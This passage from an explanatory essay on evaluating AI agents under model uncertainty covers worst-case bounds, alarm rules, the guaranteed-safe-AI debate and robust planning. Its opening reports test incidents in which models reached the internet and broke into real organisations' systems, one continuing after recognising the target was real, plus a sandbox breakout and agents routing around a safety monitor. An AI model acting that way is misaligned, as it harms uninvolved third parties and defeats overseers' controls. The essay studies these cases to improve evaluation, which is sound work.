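An agent's actions can also take effect in places the range does not cover. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company's Claude models had to break into fictional systems. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that provided the tests, had left internet access open. In three incidents, models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

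The evaluators had in effect assigned zero probability to any outcome outside the test environment. Widening the ranges for the outcomes inside it would not have corrected this mistake.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that were involved in the incidents. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and a 95% chance of including at least one would have required sampling about 55,000. Checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have tested the false assumption directly. Anthropic lists this check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, along with live monitoring and closer review of transcripts and network logs. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic discovered them only in late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by then hadn't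 noticed anything.

The models received the same false information as the evaluators and reacted differently to signs that it was wrong. One continued after recognising that its target was real. Another suspected that it was on the real internet but then concluded again that everything was simulated. The newest stopped when it concluded that the target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. Even so, evaluators can't rely on an agent to notice their mistakes.

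Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed a different kind of incident, in which models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In that case, checking for open connections before the test might not have revealed a problem. Evaluators therefore also need to monitor the test environment's boundary while the agent runs, especially if its task is to find weaknesses in computer systems.

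### Checking the range

One way to test a range is to build it from part of the data and compare it with the rest. Holding out the latest month or a whole data centre is a stronger test than a random split, because a random split takes both parts from the same conditions. Suppose the range allows a failure probability of up to 0.15, and 45 of 200 held-out attempts fail. The exact 95% interval from those attempts begins at about 0.17, so the range doesn't fit the held-out conditions.

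Pooled results can still hide frequent errors in some conditions. For sets meant to contain the true state of the environment, Simeone distinguishes coverage for each observation from the weaker requirement of coverage on average over observations. If 90% of cases occur at night, sets that contain the true state in every nighttime case but only half of the daytime cases still have 95% average coverage. Held-out data also can't reveal an error that affects every record in the same way, such as counting silent errors as successes.

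Once the agent is in use, the operator can compare its results with the bounds. An alarm rule fixes in advance how much evidence is enough to act on. For a limit of 0.15 on the failure probability, one such rule is:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each failure, multiply the score by 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67. After any other result, multiply it by 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88.
3. Raise the alarm when the score reaches 100.

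These factors compare the limit with a failure probability of 0.25, which the operator particularly wants to detect. If the real probability is no more than 0.15, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the agent runs. Confidence sequences rely on the same reasoning. If the real probability is 0.25, the alarm comes after about 140 attempts on average, and by then the agent has done permanent damage about 35 times. If it is 0.20, the alarm takes more than 2,000 attempts on average. So when failures are irreversible, the operator also needs to watch for earlier warning signs, such as a missing backup. The rule also can't detect failures that the log records as successes.

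Detection is much faster when each action has only one correct result. Pan and colleagues changed the hidden mechanics of a game so that each click altered 110 or 146 cells of the screen instead of 38. The rules their system had learned from the original game rejected all 4,031 transitions from the changed game. In another game, though, the learned rules rejected up to 0.5% of valid transitions on new screens, so treating every rejection as an alarm would produce some false alarms. In the retry example, no single recorded result can contradict the range, because all three are possible.

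Evaluators can prepare for unlisted outcomes by adding a catch-all outcome, "anything else", which counts as a failure and has its own upper bound. Suppose this bound is 0.05 per attempt. If the evaluator leaves the other intervals unchanged, the worst-case model has probabilities of 0.6 for finishing, 0.20 for a retry, 0.15 for a listed failure and 0.05 for the catch-all. The success rate is then 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, still above the 0.73 in the example with silent errors. Because those errors were recorded as finishes, the evaluator also has to reduce the lower bound on finishing from 0.6 to 0.55, which lowers the worst-case success rate to 0.73.

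The bound on the probability of the catch-all category needs separate evidence. If auditors examine 59 attempts in full and find no unlisted outcome, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such outcomes is about 5%, but this covers only outcomes that the audit would have detected. Counting an unlisted outcome as an ordinary failure may also understate the harm. In the Anthropic incidents, the harm fell on organisations that had no part in the tests.

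Small errors in a model also matter more in longer runs. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an agent that provably meets its requirement in a model, where the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Over n steps, the agent should meet the requirement in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.001, this is about 0.90 for 100 steps and 0.37 for 1,000.

Any change to the agent or its environment requires a new evaluation, but not always new data. If only the policy has changed, the old ranges still apply wherever the logs cover the new policy's actions. A change to the database requires new attempts. The operator may not know about some changes, such as an unannounced update by a model's provider, so they should also give each evaluation an expiry date.

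An alarm is useful only if the operator can then prevent harm. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and found that monitoring during a run was the most mature way to enforce safety rules. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. But its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences. In another study, on τ-bench, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow field.

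### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build a trustworthy range for an advanced AI system in an open-ended setting. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of approaches called "guaranteed safe AI". A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the system meets the specification in the model. The world model has the same role as an uncertainty set, and it should cover every future effect that matters for safety.

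They offer three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model:

- The model can include its own uncertainty. For human behaviour, for example, it can contain a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check all of them.
- An AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
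- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

The second reply is the weakest. A planner needs to find only one course of action that works, but a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong. An AI system's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may have to be less accurate to remain interpretable. The third reply is fair, but explicit assumptions can still be false.

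In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. The verification gave no guarantee about the other 80%. Dickson also argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

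A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that the proponents proposed something narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That proof would not require a model of the whole body. But the guarantee would not cover a dangerous pathogen that nobody had listed, so it would have the same weakness as the retry example.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by a co-author of the original proposal, replies that a model can be right without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. The essay also recommends a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a more cautious backup controller if they disagree. In one design, the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still recover after the next two steps, not that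 the main controller is safe over a long run. The operator can also deploy the system for a fixed period and shut it down unless it passes verification again. These measures help only if a safe backup exists and the monitor detects the problem before an irreversible action.

A commenter on that essay, who had attended the workshop where the researchers drafted the proposal, rejected the claim that such over-approximations could be both correct and informative. He also complained that advocates limit the approach to closed, well-understood settings when arguing that it is feasible, but stress the need for guarantees on current or near-future AI when arguing that it is important. Another commenter asked how anyone would construct a correct over-approximation of human psychology.

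Researchers disagree mainly about whether a range for an open-ended setting can be wide enough to contain the truth and still narrow enough to be useful. A range that allows every outcome is certain to be correct, but it makes the worst-case success rate zero. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) finds that when agents must pursue any goal from a very large collection, a few hard goals can similarly make a guarantee for all of them meaningless. It proposes identifying the transitions on which the agent's behaviour implies an accurate model. In an example with a locked door, these are mainly the steps needed to find the key and open the door. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that agents should learn models that software can verify, and should refine these models as they interact with their surroundings. It cites earlier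 work that measured the error of learned models.

Pan and colleagues' work is evidence that a system can learn such a model of an unfamiliar world. Their models reproduced the winning sequences of all 183 levels in 25 public games. But the games are small, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Pan and colleagues also prove that a proof of impossibility in the model also holds in the real game if the model can reproduce every optimal way of winning. This condition is hard to confirm without already knowing the real game's best solutions.

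The proponents' largest practical effort is the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme dropped plans to fund specialised AI systems because general ones were improving faster than expected. It turned instead to broader tools for mathematical verification, with a formally verified firewall as a possible first demonstration. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, names cybersecurity as the initial focus and leaves open how quickly the methods can expand into other fields. An earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

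Ammann expects that, as AI systems do more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit. Both are hard to get right. On one benchmark cited by Dantas and colleagues, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. Their review also found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a language-model agent's whole task. A verified firewall would be valuable, but its behaviour follows largely from its code, so verifying one would not show whether anyone can set useful bounds on how people will respond to an AI system.

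## From bounds to a verdict on the agent

If the three intervals in the retry example contain the true odds, the migration agent's success rate lies between 0.80 and 0.94. Every model in the range gives a rate above 0.75, so an operator who requires 0.75 can deploy the agent. An operator who requires 0.95 should reject it, because even the best model falls short. The bounds can't determine whether the agent meets a requirement of 0.85, since the best guess gives 0.875 but some models in the range give less than 0.85. The evaluator can then collect more data, using intervals that stay valid when testing continues, or judge the agent by something other than its worst case.

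### Four criteria

| Criterion | Question | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | How low can the agent's average result be under any model in the range? | One implausible model can decide the verdict |
| Worst-case regret | How much better could another policy have done under the same model? | An agent can have no regret on a task that it nearly always fails |
| Value in a stated share of models | What does the agent achieve in, say, 90% of models? | It needs a probability for each model and ignores how bad the other 10% are |
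| Largest tolerable widening | How far can the range widen before the agent misses its requirement? | It depends on the starting point and on how the evaluator measures the widening |

The regret of a policy π under a model P is

regret(π, P) = maximum over π′ of R(π′, P) − R(π, P),

and the worst-case regret is the highest value of this over the uncertainty set. In the retry example, making an attempt is the only action, so no other policy could do better. The regret is zero even under a model in which the agent almost always destroys the records.

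These criteria can rank the same two agents differently. In the three-state model from the first section, action A leads to the good state with probability p, which is between 0.4 and 0.8, with a best guess of 0.6. The return is 4.74 times the chance of reaching that state. One agent always takes A, and the other tosses a coin to choose between A and B. In the third row below, every p in the range is equally likely, and in the fourth, the operator requires a return of 2.

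| | Always A | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | 1.89 | 2.37 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.95 | 1.42 |
| Value reached in 90% of models | 2.08 | 2.37 |
| Largest tolerable error in p | 0.18 | Any |

The coin toss has the better worst case but also the higher regret, because it gives up a lot if p turns out to be 0.8. The last two rows depend on numbers that the evaluator chooses. If the operator cares about only half of the models, always taking A reaches 2.84 and beats the coin toss. If the requirement is 2.5, the coin toss fails even under the best guess, while always taking A tolerates an error of 0.07.

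Regret suits an operator who has to deploy some agent and wants to avoid picking the wrong one. It can't show whether any of the agents is safe enough, so an operator worried about irreversible damage needs the worst-case value or the tolerable widening. The evaluator should choose both the criterion and the requirement before seeing any results.

### How much error the agent can survive

Suppose the operator of the migration agent requires a success rate of 0.75. If the lower limit on finishing stays at 0.6 and f is the upper limit on irreversible failure, the worst-case success rate is

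0.6/(0.6 + f).

This equals 0.75 when f is 0.20, so the upper limit on failure can rise from 0.15 to 0.20 before the agent misses the requirement. The other limits matter less. Even if the lower limit on finishing were zero, the upper limits on retries and failures would keep the probability of finishing at 0.55 or more and the success rate at about 0.79.

The margin is smaller if several limits are wrong at once. When every limit moves outwards by δ, the worst-case success rate is (0.6 − δ)/0.75, and the margin for δ is only 0.0375. The silent errors in the previous section moved 0.05 of probability from finishing to failure, which is more than this margin.

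An evaluator can also look for the tolerable error without having a range. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, do this for agents with unreliable sensors. In a POMDP, or partially observable MDP, the agent receives a noisy observation instead of the true state. The evaluator supplies the policy, a best guess of how often the sensor gives each reading, and the largest acceptable loss of value. The method finds the largest δ for which the loss stays acceptable even if each of those probabilities is wrong by up to δ.

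1. Compute the agent's value under the best guess.
2. Check whether the loss is acceptable when δ is 1. If it is, stop, because the agent tolerates any error that the method considers.
3. Otherwise, try a δ halfway between the largest value known to be acceptable (at first 0) and the smallest known to be unacceptable (at first 1).
4. Give every observation probability an interval that extends δ on either side of the best guess, and compute the worst-case value.
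5. Accept or reject this δ, and return to the third step until the two values nearly meet. Report the accepted one.

The search works because a larger δ only adds models to the set, so the worst case can't improve. Applied to the best guess in the retry example, with a requirement of 0.75, the search would reject δ values of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, accept 0.0625, and converge to 0.10.

Kraske and colleagues tested their method on three standard problems. In Tiger, the agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger. In RockSample, a rover uses a sensor to decide which rocks are worth collecting. In Baby, a carer decides when to feed a baby based on its crying. The table gives the largest tolerable error in the observation probabilities.

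| Acceptable loss of value | Tiger | RockSample | Baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.1413 | 0.0268 |
| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.7063 | 0.1405 |
| 85% | 0.0469 | 1 | 0.4980 |

An error of 1.5 percentage points can reduce the Tiger agent's value by a quarter. The RockSample rover can lose at most about 35% of its value, however wrong its sensor is. In tests with at least 100,000 randomly drawn sensor models per setting, no loss exceeded the calculated bound. The worst losses came very close to it, so the bounds were not overcautious in these problems.

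The answer also depends on whether the sensor error stays fixed or can vary with what the agent has already seen. In a small example, a rover examines sand before crossing it. When the operator accepted a 10% loss, the tolerable error was 0.108 if the error was fixed and 0.101 if it could vary. Allowing the error to vary is therefore more cautious, and it is easier to compute. The computation with a varying error took about half an hour on a model with 1.5 million states, while the one with a fixed error ran out of memory on two small Tiger problems.

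Two agents can look equally good and still differ in this margin. Kraske and colleagues compared two policies for inspecting manufactured parts, one designed for a measuring machine that is 99% accurate and the other for one that is about 90% accurate. With the machine it was designed for, each policy accepts roughly one faulty part in a hundred. But the second policy stays within the operator's limit on faulty parts with much less accurate measurements than the first can tolerate, unless that limit is so loose that measurements hardly matter.

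The method assumes that a reading with zero probability under the best guess never occurs. For example, if the model gives black images zero probability, the margin does not cover a camera failure that produces them.

### The dispute over info-gap theory

A margin around a best guess is less informative when the guess may be far from the truth. This is the main criticism of info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed for decisions under severe uncertainty and which engineers and conservation biologists have used. The theory measures a decision's robustness by how far reality can depart from an estimate before the result becomes unacceptable. Sniedovich objects that the theory examines only values near the estimate, which is likely to be substantially wrong under severe uncertainty. He considers such a measure suitable for small errors around a good estimate.

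Suppose one agent misses its requirement only when the server load is between 0.60 and 0.65, and another misses it at every load above 0.70. If the best guess of the load is 0.5, the first agent tolerates an error of 0.10 and the second an error of 0.20. The second has the larger margin, although it fails at 30% of the possible loads and the first at only 5%.

Defenders of the theory reply that the estimate is the best one available, so it is useful to know how wrong it can be. They add that a search over every possibility may have no lower limit. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that the truth lies within the margin. The retry example avoids this problem if the margin extends a range that already has 95% coverage. An evaluator with only a guess should report the margin as a measure of sensitivity and say what evidence there is about the size of the error.

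### The objection from pessimism

The main objection to worst-case evaluation is that it ignores likelihood, so a single far-fetched model can give a good agent a poor rating. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't respond to the drone's decisions, so planning as if it were an opponent may be too cautious. An evaluator who ignores known links between probabilities makes the worst case even more pessimistic.

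This objection applies to the migration agent's worst model, which has probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 and gives a success rate of 0.80. The 240 logged attempts were about 230 times as probable under the best guess as under that model. But an operator who requires 0.85 can't settle the matter by ignoring the worst model, because the agent also falls short under models that fit the log much better. With probabilities of 0.68, 0.2 and 0.12, its success rate is exactly 0.85, and the logged results are only about 1.6 times as probable under the best guess as under this model. Slightly worse probabilities would take the agent below the requirement. The objection is a good reason not to treat 0.80 as the likely result, but it doesn't justify deploying the agent.

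Defenders of worst-case evaluation reply that averaging over the models requires a probability for each one, which the range doesn't supply. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism picks new probabilities before every round. Someone convinced that the first machine pays better would choose it and might win only 30% of the time. Someone following the worst-case rule would choose the second, which pays at least 40% of the time on average. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, treating all the probabilities as equally likely would lead to the same choice. Their example therefore shows that the decision depends on the assumed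 likelihoods, but not that assuming likelihoods leads to bad decisions.

Supporters of probabilistic methods also argue that a separate worst-case rule is unnecessary, citing theorems that any decision rule no other rule improves on can be derived from some set of probabilities. But the theorems don't determine which probabilities the evaluator should use. If there are records of how often each condition occurs, as with the weather in the drone example, the evaluator should use them and report the value in a stated share of models. Without such records, the choice of probabilities may decide the verdict, and the worst case at least doesn't depend on that choice.

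A range built from data already uses some evidence about likelihood, because confidence intervals leave out models that fit the data badly. If the verdict still depends on an implausible model, the evaluator can identify that model and collect new data that would rule it out.

### Agents that tie in the worst case

Two agents can have the same worst-case value and differ under every other model. In an example from Abate and colleagues, an agent starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach one with a reward of 1 per step. One action gets it there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. Once there, it returns to the starting state with probability 0.5 at each step. The discount factor is 0.9.

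| ξ | Return with the first action | Return with the second action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 2.47 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 6.21 |

If ξ is zero, neither action ever leads to a reward, so every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Every policy is therefore optimal by the worst-case criterion, although the second action is better for any other ξ.

Abate and colleagues recommend breaking ties between policies with the highest worst-case value by choosing a "best-effort" policy, meaning one that no other policy strictly dominates. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. They prove that a best-effort policy with the highest worst-case value always exists if the uncertainty in each state is independent of the others. Their algorithm first finds the policies with the highest worst-case value. If several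 tie, it keeps those with the best result under the most favourable model. It breaks any remaining ties by comparing how quickly the value changes as the model moves from one extreme towards the other.

Abate and colleagues tested the idea on grids where an agent tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible and stays where it is when it slips. The agent has two actions for each direction. The first has a fixed probability of slipping, and the second has a probability that lies in an interval whose upper end is that fixed value. The two actions are equally good in the worst case, but the second is better whenever its probability of slipping is below the upper end. They ran the model checker PRISM with the actions listed in different orders and recorded how often its policy chose the better action.

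| Number of states | Better action listed second | Random order | Better action listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.9% | 59.6% | 89.9% |
| 900 | 23.3% | 62.0% | 87.4% |
| 10,000 | 21.2% | 39.3% | 85.4% |

PRISM mostly kept the first action it found with the best worst-case value, so the quality of the policy depended on the order in which the model listed the actions. Breaking ties with a second calculation, which used the most favourable odds, raised the share to 100% in every case. This roughly doubled the run time on the small grids but added only about 11% on the largest. The experiment shows that the tie-breaker works, but not how often it is needed, because the designers built a tie into every move.

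The criterion leaves some pairs of agents unranked. In the example with actions A and B, always taking A is better when p is above 0.5 and tossing a coin is better when p is below 0.5, so neither dominates. The criterion also applies only to exact ties, so an agent with a worst case of 0.801 ranks above one with 0.800 even if the second is far better under all other models. Abate and colleagues name near-ties as the next problem to study.

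An evaluator comparing two finished agents can't establish dominance from their bounds alone. In the example, the two actions' ranges overlap (0 to 4.50 and 0 to 6.21), although the second action is never worse. The evaluator has to compare both agents under the same model each time, which can be harder to compute than either worst case.

### What guarding against the worst case costs

An agent built for the worst case may do worse in ordinary conditions. Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues measured this in *Online Robust Planning Under Model Uncertainty* by comparing two planners. One simulates possible futures before each move, using the least favorable probabilities within a set distance of its model. The other is a standard planner that uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

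Their first test used an 8 by 8 version of the frozen lake. The agent's true probability of moving in the intended direction was 40%, but the model used for planning overstated this probability next to holes by the amount in the first column. The scores are average discounted returns over 1,000 runs, with standard errors of about 0.01.

| Overstatement next to holes | Robust planner | Standard planner |
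|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.123 |
| 0.3 | 0.145 | 0.109 |
| 0.4 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| 0.6 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

With the smallest error, the planners' scores did not clearly differ. With the largest, the standard planner's model included no chance of slipping next to a hole, and the robust planner scored almost 50% higher. A standard planner with the true odds scored 0.249, so robust planning recovered only part of the loss. The robust planner also had an advantage that designers seldom have. Its method requires a known limit on the error, and the experiment applied caution only where the model was wrong.

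In the second test, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart. The planning model underestimated random disturbances in a narrow zone. The robust planner's score hardly changed as the real disturbances grew. It scored lower than the standard planner when the disturbances were small and higher when they were large.

Aryal and colleagues found a similar trade-off with an agent based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them and prepares for the worst where it doesn't. The agent chose repeatedly between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. They compared this agent with ordinary Bayesian agents, which start from an assumed probability that the world is risky. Regret is the expected shortfall in reward against the best policy for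 the true world, and the last two columns give its median and 95th percentile across the sampled worlds.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

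The cautious agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong expectations, but no better than one with correct expectations. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent with correct expectations. If we treat the medians as typical, the cautious agent beats a Bayesian agent that expects 1% of worlds to be risky only when more than about 6% are. So an operator deciding whether caution is worthwhile needs some idea of how likely risky worlds are. The study is a proof of concept with very simple decisions, and its numbers depend on the chosen size of the catastrophe.

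Planning for the worst case need not be slower. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) prove that as the number of simulations grows, the error in their worst-case planner's estimates shrinks at the same rate as in the standard method.

### What an evaluation report must state

A reader can't judge a worst-case figure without knowing how the evaluator got it. The second column below shows what an evaluator might report about the migration agent, using the exact intervals from the 240 logged attempts.

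| Item | Migration agent | Sign of a hollow claim |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and requirement | Named version and tools; success rate of at least 0.75, set before testing | A requirement chosen after the results |
| Range and its source | Exact intervals from 240 attempts on copies of the database | Limits with no data or mechanism behind them |
| Coverage | 95% for all three intervals together | 95% for each interval separately, or no figure |
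| Independence | Logged attempts share no hidden cause; only one state has uncertain odds | No word on which probabilities can vary separately |
| Persistence | Bound holds whether the odds stay fixed or change between attempts | A bound for fixed odds applied to changing conditions |
| Method | Exact calculation for an interval MDP | The lowest score from a set of tests, presented as a bound |
| Both bounds | 0.80 and 0.93, with a best guess of 0.875 | Only the best guess, or a lower bound near zero |
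| Margin | Upper limit on failure can rise from 0.16 to 0.21 | A margin with no evidence about likely errors |
| Expiry | Any change to the agent or database, and six months at the latest | No date or condition |

The report should also give the worst model, so readers can check the result and judge how plausible the model is. Here its probabilities are 0.624 for finishing, 0.220 for a retry and 0.156 for failure, which gives 0.624/(0.624 + 0.156) = 0.80.

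Even a report with every item filled in can be uninformative if the requirement is too easy. Readers can check by asking whether a trivial agent would also pass. In the cruise-control benchmark described earlier, a car that held its speed would have passed.
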